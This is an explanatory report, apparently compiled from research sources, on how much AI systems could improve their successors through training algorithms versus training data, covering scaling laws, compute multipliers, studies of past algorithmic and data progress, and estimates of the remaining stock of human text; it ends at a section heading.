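# How far AI systems can improve the algorithms that train their successors, as opposed to the data

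## What counts as the algorithm and what counts as the data?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors, and the successors then improve it further. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that a machine good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could then do the same. The loop doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, it can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres together, so long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this demanding condition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who from 2001 used the term only for improvements to a system's capacity to improve, not to its performance on some task.

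A language model gets most of its abilities from training, so an AI system can help build a better successor by changing the data the successor learns from or the training algorithm, meaning the rules by which it learns from given data. The two are easy to tell apart in the simplest cases, but in much of modern training the boundary is partly a convention, and the choice of convention affects how much progress people credit to algorithms.

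### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A training step starts with a batch of text. At each position, the training program takes the probability p that the model gave the actual next token and computes −log p, which is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The average of these values over the batch is the loss, and the formula that defines it is the objective.

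The program then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. Last comes the update rule (the optimizer), which turns the gradient into a change of the weights. The simplest one is plain gradient descent:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the weights, ∇L for the gradient of the loss on this batch, and η for the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the length of the step. The program fetches the next batch and repeats, often many thousands of times. The batch is the data. The loss L and the subtraction make up the core of the training algorithm, and η is a hyperparameter, a number that the algorithm takes as given. Practitioners seldom use the plain rule for language models. Adam, long the usual choice, keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares, and sizes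 the step for each weight accordingly.

Developers train a model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict very large amounts of text, and post-training then shapes it for tasks and behaviour. The programmer Simon Willison gives the quantities for nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open model of about 561 million parameters. It pretrains on about 24 gigabytes of educational web text, then trains on 568,000 examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, and finishes with 21,400 examples of supervised fine-tuning. The model predicts tokens throughout these stages, and the main change is in the text it trains on.

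In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a later kind of post-training, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a verifier, such as a test suite or an answer key, scores each one. Nobody supplies a text to imitate. In simplified form, the program then moves the weights along (r − r̄) · ∇log p(attempt), where r is the attempt's score and r̄ is the group's average score. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, is based on this idea.

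### What the successor inherits

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents redesign training algorithms, divides the work that such agents could automate into three levels: systems engineering, data and algorithmic design. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a very small model as quickly as possible, shows all three. Competitors train the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, using one machine with eight H100 graphics processors. By May 2025, they had cut the time from 45 minutes to under three (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025, *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*).

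One of those records came from spreading the computation better over the eight processors, which cut the run from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. The next came from a newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software framework, which cut it to 12.0 minutes. Both changes are systems engineering, because the model gets the same training in less time, and a successor can be trained with the faster code. Chi and colleagues note that the hardware limits how much time such changes can save.

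An earlier record cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes with a new update rule called Muon. Many of a model's weights sit in matrices, and an ordinary update tends to change each matrix a lot in a few directions and very little in the rest. Muon evens out the size of the change across directions before applying it. The successor inherits a learning rule, and it need not resemble the model on which people found that rule. According to the blogger varunneal, the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 adopted Muon to train them.

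Suppose someone changes only the data, leaving the training script as it is and running a classifier over the web text to remove spam and near-duplicates. If the model then reaches the target sooner, the gain lies in the corpus, which a successor of any design can inherit and train on. But a larger successor usually needs more text, so a corpus of fixed size meets less and less of the need. An update rule has no such limit, though it may work less well on a bigger model. Chi and colleagues go further and expect most of any compounding to come from the algorithmic level, an empirical claim that does not follow from the definitions.

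Some well-known self-improving systems change neither the data nor the training algorithm of any successor model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, changes only what Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, call the "harness", or scaffolding, which is everything around a model that makes it an agent: its prompts, tools, memory and the code that connects them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent edit its own code for 80 rounds and tested each new version on programming tasks. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%, while the language model inside stayed frozen. Zhang and colleagues left the rewriting of training scripts to future work. The system does fit the wide definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), which requires only that a system helps to modify itself,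 keeps the change and uses the revised version afterwards.

### Where the line blurs

The number of edited lines is a poor guide to whether an edit tuned an algorithm or replaced it. Chi and colleagues go by what the edit touches. A hyperparameter is a number that the algorithm takes as given, while an algorithmic change rewrites the loss or the update. Doubling the learning rate η is therefore tuning, but swapping gradient descent for Muon is an algorithmic change. This distinction works most of the time, but less well when changing a number switches something on. Many update rules have a momentum setting, which carries part of the previous step over into the next, and raising it from 0 to 0.9 turns plain gradient descent into a different method. Similarly, raising a penalty's weight from zero adds a term to the loss. The problem remains even in a contest designed to isolate the optimizer.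 The company Prime Intellect describes a speedrun track that fixes the model, its architecture and the data, but leaves open the optimizer together with its learning rate, schedule, initialization and weight decay.

A data mixture, which sets how often a model trains on each example, can be written into either the data pipeline or the objective. Suppose a corpus has n examples with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, and the program draws example i with probability pᵢ. The average gradient is Σ pᵢ∇ℓᵢ. It stays the same if the program instead draws all examples equally often and multiplies the loss of example i by n·pᵢ. Showing the model twice as much code is therefore equivalent, up to random noise, to counting its mistakes on code double. It seems most natural to count a curriculum, which sets the order of the examples, as data if that order exists before training starts, and as part of the learning procedure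 if a sampler uses the model's current errors to pick the next batch.

Reward design is mathematically part of the algorithm, because the reward is what reinforcement learning tries to increase, so a new reward is a new objective. In practice, though, laboratories obtain rewards bundled with problems and verifiers, as "environments", and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, counts these as a data-related cost, a category on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. An agent that writes 10,000 new problems with answer keys has made data, while one that adds partial credit for a half-solved problem has changed the objective, even if both edits end up in the same file.

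In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher. If the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way, only the corpus is new. In on-policy distillation, one of the ten tasks in AI4AI-Bench, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a training signal for each token, so the loss is different. Either form can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT, an early case that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

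Reinforcement learning that generates its own data is the hardest case to classify as algorithm or data. Another AI4AI-Bench task trains a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and the training program generates the boards and the attempts as it runs. An agent may change what the model sees by changing how the program builds boards, orders them and collects attempts. It may also change how the model learns from them, by changing the reward and the weight update. All five are rules in a program, though, and because the model produces the attempts, even a new update rule changes the data from the next step on.

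Finally, some data filters are themselves programs, and some of these compute gradients or solve an optimization problem to decide which texts to keep. Chi and colleagues class them as data work, because the resulting dataset goes into an otherwise unchanged trainer and what the successor inherits "is data, not a learning rule". That is reasonable if only the dataset is passed on. But if the developers keep the filter and run it again on next year's web text, the successor's makers also inherit a procedure, which is as reusable as an optimizer. Chi and colleagues are also inconsistent about where data belongs. When they sort what agents changed in their benchmark, they group the training data with the loss and the update rule under "how the model learns".

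An experiment can settle many of these cases better than a definition can. Researchers can train one model with the old algorithm on the new data and another with the new algorithm on the old data, then see which model keeps the gain. This is straightforward for a filtered corpus or a new optimizer, but awkward for the Sokoban program, because the only data to transfer would be a recording of one model's attempts, which fits another model badly.

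### How to measure a gain

To compare such different changes, researchers convert them into computation. A training run costs roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token and each parameter, the program spends about two operations on the prediction and about four on the gradient. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula for the final loss, a scaling law:

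L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and it shrinks as N grows. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the last term, B/D^β, to training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Using data reconstructed from a published figure, they estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

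The formula shows how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. Gopher, a 2021 model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13, so it was too big for its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues spent the same compute on Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Both of its terms are 0.08, and the predicted loss falls from 2.00 to 1.97. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had led developers to put most extra compute into size. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is best only for minimizing loss at a given training budget. Developers who want a model that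 is cheap to run train a smaller one for longer.

The exact form of the law is still open to revision. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the practical advice robust, but *Skaling* (2026), which couples N and D instead of adding a separate term for each, has lower prediction errors in most of its comparisons. The simple version is good enough for a rough picture. With the best split between N and D, the loss above E falls roughly as C^−0.18, so halving it takes nearly 50 times the compute.

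This is why methods that save compute are so valuable. A method's compute multiplier is the compute the old method needs to reach a given performance, divided by the compute the new method needs. If the new optimizer reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its multiplier is 3. Using it with the full compute budget would have the same effect as tripling the compute, and would remove about 18% of the loss above E. Epoch AI calls the product of the multiplier and actual compute "effective compute". It warns that the multiplier may differ between small and large runs, so a figure from a 124-million-parameter model might not hold for a large one.

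The multiplier also doesn't show whether the saving came from the algorithm or the data. An optimizer that gets more out of each token can lower B, and so can a cleaner corpus, because the constants describe one algorithm on one body of text. Epoch AI's examples of changes that yield a multiplier are rotary embeddings, which tell the model where each token is in the text, and the filtering of training data. Both are called "algorithmic progress" in much of the literature, a term Epoch AI concedes is "probably a bit of a misnomer".

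## How much past progress came from algorithms and how much from data?

Most published estimates of "algorithmic progress" include gains from better data. Researchers compare language models from different years, estimate how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The size of this remainder is uncertain, and the split between algorithms and data is even more uncertain.

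### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known figure comes from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. From hundreds of historical models, Ho's team estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well falls about threefold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. The gain from 2012 to 2023 came to a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later tried to trace that gain to particular inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

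Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, returned to the question with test scores. A single test is of little use over a long period, because early models score near zero on it and later ones near 100%. They therefore fitted one formula to 1,324 scores that 179 models had obtained on 38 tests:

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of test b, α_b is how steeply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so it doesn't assume a trend in advance. According to Epoch AI, combining these capabilities with estimates of training compute gave a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with intervals running from 2 to 50 across families of models.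 A different regression gave a 20-fold yearly fall, and direct comparisons of models gave a central value of 10-fold, with individual estimates from 2 to 400.

The estimates vary so widely partly because developers rarely publish their training compute. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year. The 2024 study's statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that dropping this assumption could make the estimated rate up to nine times slower. Ho's best guess, for all training including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

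Laboratories' figures are hard to check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), an essay by someone who says he has never trained a language model, suggests that this number may include some double counting. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips, its hardware utilization drops from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for each other, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. If the laboratory counts the repair as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips as extra compute, it counts the same improvement twice. Figures in a comment under the essay are consistent with this concern. A 2019 run on a single chip reached 30% of peak speed, and Meta's Llama 3.1 reached about 40% on 16,000 chips in 2024. Systems engineers' hard work in those years mostly kept utilization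 from falling.

A tenfold yearly gain would compound to a millionfold over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with how similar the two models' designs are. It sees two plausible explanations: better data, and a few inventions that save more compute in larger training runs.

### The case for data

Epoch AI considers Beren Millidge's August 2025 argument the best available case for crediting better data. Millidge, who works in the field, held that there had been few big algorithmic inventions in the preceding years and that most of what forecasters called algorithmic progress was data progress. His main example is the Chinese model Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 of 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was also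 trained on large amounts of generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions, which are close to what the tests measure. Millidge also noted that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply laboratories with human-made training data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars.

This was a practitioner's judgement, as Millidge said, and Qwen3 also used more training compute than Llama 2, so the comparison is weak evidence. He proposed a test that could give stronger evidence, in which models are trained with each combination of old and new recipes and old and new data at a fixed compute budget.

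### Old recipes on new text

In September 2026 a small team published an experiment of this kind, covering pretraining from 2019 to 2025. For each year they chose one public corpus and one openly published recipe (the architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning-rate schedule). The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on scrapes of the whole web, filtered with a classifier trained to predict which texts improve a model.

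The team trained all 49 pairings at a budget of 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and measured how scores rise with compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They looked for the best model size for each pairing and budget. Because losses on different corpora are not comparable, they scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a compute multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one. The equivalent annual multipliers are 1.51 for data and 1.24 for recipes.

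Changing the corpus and recipe together produced a gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. This is well below the 44× or so that comes from multiplying their separate gains, 12.0× for the corpus and 3.7× for the recipe. A model that already had the 2025 corpus therefore gained only another 1.25× or so from the 2025 recipe. Still, the recipes and corpora don't seem to interfere with each other. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a fixed number of points for each recipe plus a fixed number for each corpus accounted for 88% of the variation in scores.

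The puzzle may arise because the amount of compute a gain in points is worth depends on how steeply scores rise with compute. In an invented example, tenfold compute adds 4 points on the old corpus and 10 on the new one, while the new recipe adds 2 points on either. On the old corpus, those 2 points are worth half of a tenfold step, so the recipe's multiplier is 10^0.5, or 3.2. On the new corpus, they are worth a fifth of a step, so the multiplier is 10^0.2, or 1.6. The gains in points add up exactly at every budget, but the combined multiplier is smaller than the product of the separate ones. Noise may also explain part of the real gap, because the team did only one training run for each cell of the grid.

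Two results show how much the answer depends on the test. The Pile, a corpus with 22 kinds of sources including patents, court opinions and program code, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with multiple-choice questions in plain English, and a coding test might well have reversed the order. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's at 10¹⁹ FLOP, although it had a lower loss on held-out educational text. Because each year is represented by only one recipe and one corpus, results like these can shift the totals.

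The experiment was also very small, with the largest run using about 1/50,000 of the compute used to train Gopher, a 2021 model. The team did not test generated data, purchased expert data or reinforcement learning. All runs used the same tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the team could not measure the benefit of methods that make longer texts manageable.

The experimenters themselves warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was making it possible to use more compute. As models and computing clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Much architecture research addressed these problems, for instance by moving normalization steps to keep training stable, or by activating only part of the model for each token. Most of these problems don't occur in small runs, so a method that prevents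 them gets a multiplier near 1 there, even if a large run would fail without it.

### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much individual algorithmic improvements contributed. They took a small Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million parameters, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older one. For each modern component, they calculated a compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the model needs to reach the same loss with the older component. The multiplier was 1.44 for rotary embeddings over the original method of marking positions, 1.17 for a newer activation function, 1.87 for normalizing before each layer instead of after it, and 1.67 for the AdamW optimizer over stochastic gradient descent. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

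Multiplying such figures exaggerates the total here as well. The individual savings from four changes multiply to a factor of 3.55, but Gundlach and colleagues found a saving of only 1.33 when they reverted all four at once. The components of each recipe suited one another, so replacing just one makes them work less well together. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to a Model T engine, which would do worse in a modern car than in a Model T. The combined figure also depends on the method, since fitted curves give 1.33 and a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7.

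These gains are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues found most of the rest in changes that are scale-dependent, which means that their compute multiplier varies with the size of the training run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026 by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the difference with figures like these:

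| | Multiplier at 10¹⁵ FLOP | Multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent method | 2 | 2 |
| Scale-dependent method | 2 | 1,000 |

The largest example is the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer, introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and found that the reducible part of the loss falls with training compute C as C^−0.067 for the LSTM and as C^−0.093 for the Transformer. If the Transformer's compute grows tenfold, the LSTM's must grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to match its loss. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute at equal loss therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. Within the range they measured, this ratio rose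 from 7.9 to 29.

The gain from Chinchilla's balance between model size and data also depends on scale. Below about 10²⁰ FLOP, following the older advice to put most extra compute into model size wastes little, but the waste grows with the budget. For a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of 352 times from the Transformer, 3.7 times from Chinchilla's balance and 2.6 times from everything else, which multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain.

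That total deserves little trust because the largest models in the scaling experiments had under 30 million parameters. Epoch AI objects that the calculation extends the LSTM's curve by about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860. There is much better evidence that the multiplier grows within the measured range, and this growth is enough to show that a single number can't describe the Transformer's advantage. Forethought adds that the list of scale-dependent changes may be too short. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, but Forethought cites two studies that found multipliers of 7 and 20, growing with compute.

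If most of the gain depends on scale, progress can be steady without a steady supply of inventions. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017, changed nothing afterwards and merely trained larger models each year, their algorithms would still seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that modern mixture-of-experts models gain about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer. Using an earlier version of their figures, Forethought calculates that the apparent gain between 2017 and 2025 shrinks from 21,400-fold to 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. This matters for any self-improvement loop limited to a fixed amount of compute.

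### Why the two answers differ

The 2026 experiment found that most of the gain came from data, while Gundlach and colleagues found that most came from two algorithmic changes, the Transformer and Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. Both can be right, because each study held constant what the other varied. The oldest recipe in the experiment, GPT-2, already used a Transformer, and the experimenters looked for the best model size for every recipe, so even GPT-2's had the benefit of Chinchilla's balance. The experiment therefore couldn't measure the gain from either change. Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on one web corpus, so they couldn't measure the gain from better data. They found an estimate of that gain in other work, a factor of at most 3, but left it out of their total because they judged it too uncertain. In the revised version of their paper, they cite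 the 2026 experiment as a sign that newer corpora may matter more.

They also measured success differently. Training on educational text can help a model a lot with exam questions but only a little with predicting an average web page. Ho's figure of 22,000 is based on how well models predict text, so better data may have contributed little to it even if it greatly improved what models can do.

Readers discussing Millidge's post online ran into this difficulty. Some thought Gundlach's results supported him, because if so few algorithms mattered, data must account for the rest of the progress. Others objected that the first version of the paper had attributed a factor of 6,930 to algorithms, which left a factor of only about 3 for data. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, rejected both readings, saying that he and his colleagues had not claimed that data filled the remaining gap or that it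 explained broader improvements in capability. Another reader accepted Millidge's point but thought it changed little for forecasts, because companies can keep finding skills their models lack, creating training material for those skills and adding it to the next training run.

The evidence on algorithmic progress since GPT-2 is fairly consistent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that all changes to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself and Chinchilla's correction, add up to perhaps a factor of 10. It checks this estimate against nanochat, Karpathy's small open model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training nanochat takes about $73 of computing time, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000. The essay divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from systems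 engineering and 8 from data. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, but anyone could test them by training nanochat on the kind of text used for GPT-2.

Without such tests, the same observation can support either side. A commenter on the essay pointed out that Gopher reached a given score on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute that two open model families from 2023 needed, and took this as a sign of better algorithms. The essay's author replied that Gopher's training set included 2.1 terabytes of books, while the corpus used to train the other two included about 0.1 terabytes.

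### Would data keep its lead in larger runs?

A method can also become less useful as scale grows, and filtering may be an example. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on the raw sample and each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as helped. At low compute the raw sample gave the worst results, but for models of 330 million parameters or more it eventually beat all five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the researchers had shuffled at random, presumably because the models could still learn which words occur together.

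Small models have limited capacity, so low-quality text harms them more than it harms large ones. The 12-fold data gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP may therefore overstate how much filtering helps a large model, as the 2026 experimenters acknowledge. Based on runs with samples of up to 10 billion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text from a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake the output of one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. Forethought estimates that today's largest training runs use around 10²⁶ FLOP, so filters should remain useful for some time, though with a shrinking advantage. Most of the corpora in the 2026 experiment are selections from the same finite stock of web text.

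Gains from post-training are even harder to divide between algorithms and data. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produced much of the later progress in mathematics and programming, but none of the experiments above includes it. As another commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* observed, the problems used in this training would have been useless before someone invented the method, so there is no obvious way to tell whether the method or the problems caused more of the gain.

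## How long will human text last, and can better training stretch it?

If better data brought much of the past gain, future gains depend partly on how much good human text is left. In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that developers would use up all high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the date to about 2028. By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than books and scientific papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times without much harm.

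### Counting the public text

The estimate starts from a simple product:

stock = number of web pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, to estimate the size of the public web. Pages in the Common Crawl archive contain about 7,000 bytes of plain text on average, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying out these central values gives about 440 trillion tokens. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, the team got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Most of the uncertainty comes from the page count, which could be anywhere from 100 to 1,200 billion.

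They checked this with an estimate based on the number of internet users instead of the number of pages. Users uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and the total across all years is about 3,100 trillion. That total includes text that search engines can't reach, so it is an upper bound. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens by their estimate, and *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 100 trillion.

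Much of this text is not worth training on. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, the best model used only a tenth of a raw Common Crawl sample. They concluded that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. The second adjustment increases the effective supply, because developers can train on the same text more than once. Earlier work suggested that repetition could make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size. The team lowered the top of this range to 5, because reaching 15 would take an impractical number of passes.

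The first adjustment keeps about a fifth of the text and the second multiplies it by about four, so the two nearly cancel out. The result is an "effective stock" of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Only about a quarter of this, perhaps 75 to 100 trillion tokens, is distinct text.

To estimate when training would use up the supply of text, the team also projected demand. One projection extended the growth of the largest training sets, which had been growing 2.4-fold a year and had around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other calculated dataset size D from expected training compute C and Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, using D = √(20C/6). When the two projections are combined, demand catches up with supply in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole supply would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

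Human text runs out sooner if developers "overtrain" smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues projected that the stock would run out in 2027 with five times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, and in 2025 with a hundred times.

### What developers have used so far

No developer has disclosed a training set anywhere near 300 trillion tokens. Tramel, in *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a web page last updated in February 2026, collects the figures that developers of open-weight models have published. These are some of the largest, with Llama 3.1 for comparison:

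| Model | Developer | Date | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 30.5 trillion |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion |

DeepSeek reports training its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and finisky's blog post *MAI-Thinking-1* reports 30 trillion for Microsoft's 2026 reasoning model of that name. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion in 2024 would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026, so the disclosed sizes are below that projection, and they have not risen since the spring of 2025. Closed laboratories may well use more, but the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra did not report how much text they used.

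Forty trillion tokens is less than a seventh of the effective stock, but around half of the distinct text that seems good enough to use. Neither comparison is exact, because the published totals can include repeated passes and material that no human wrote. Over 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion tokens are generated text, and about half of Kimi K2.5's total is a mixture of images and text. The published totals don't show whether the levelling-off is an early sign of scarcity or whether developers have found better uses for their compute.

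*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from Epoch AI, where Villalobos and Ho work, also counts images, video and audio. It puts the data available by 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens, a range too wide to rule out much. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If developers divided this between model size and data as Chinchilla's rule recommends, they would need about 32 times as much data. Starting from 35 trillion tokens, they would need over 1,100 trillion, which is above the top of the 90% interval for public text. Epoch AI concedes that finding so much data may be difficult, but expects generated text and other media to fill the gap.

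### Private messages, video and paid writers

The largest reserves of text outside the public web are in social media and messaging apps. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that each holds around 1,000 trillion tokens. Training on all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing so fast. They also doubt that any developer could use it all, because using private messages would seriously violate privacy, competing companies hold the text, and much of it is probably worse than an average web page.

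At 30 tokens per image or second of video, the web has about 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video. That is also too little to prevent a shortage, even if a model learned as much from a second of video as from 30 tokens of text. Scientific data such as genome sequences are far more plentiful, but it is unclear how much they would help a language model.

Books are good training material, but there are too few of them to add much to the total supply of text. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of about a million scanned volumes from Harvard's library, which came to 242 billion tokens after cleaning. Qwen3's training set is about 150 times that size.

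Developers can also pay people to write. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, every day for a year, would produce 70 trillion words. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars, so paid writing makes sense in small amounts, for skills that web text covers poorly. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* reported that technology companies were hiring skilled writers and subject experts to produce training material, and that OpenAI and Google were buying licences to existing content.

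### What more text is worth

Running out of new text would matter less if adding text already did little to improve models. In the scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is B/D^β. Hoffmann and colleagues originally estimated β at 0.28, so halving this term would take 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many tokens. The later correction to 0.366 reduces that to 6.6 times as many. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 from more recent experiments, which would mean 18 to 20 times as many.

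With the corrected constants, the data term is about 0.023 at 36 trillion tokens and just under 0.01 at 400 trillion. An elevenfold increase in text would lower the loss by only about 0.013, roughly half the gap that the same formula predicts between Gopher and Chinchilla. The exact numbers are doubtful because the calculation extends the curve far beyond the training runs it was fitted to.

A developer with a fixed amount of text can still make the model larger, which shrinks the size term and leaves the data term unchanged. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could improve the model as much as about two more orders of magnitude of compute would under balanced scaling, after which progress would flatten out. This roughly matches the formula. In a balanced run the two terms are about equal, so a model of unlimited size would remove about half the avoidable loss, and halving that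 loss by balanced scaling takes nearly 50 times the compute.

A bigger model can do worse than a smaller one trained on the same text, although the formula assumes it never does. Kim and colleagues trained models of several sizes on just 200 million tokens, choosing the best learning rate and number of passes for each size. Their 1.4-billion-parameter model ended with a higher loss than their 600-million-parameter one. Both had gone through the text repeatedly, and the larger one overfitted, meaning it learned peculiarities of those passages that don't help with new text.

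### Going through the same text again

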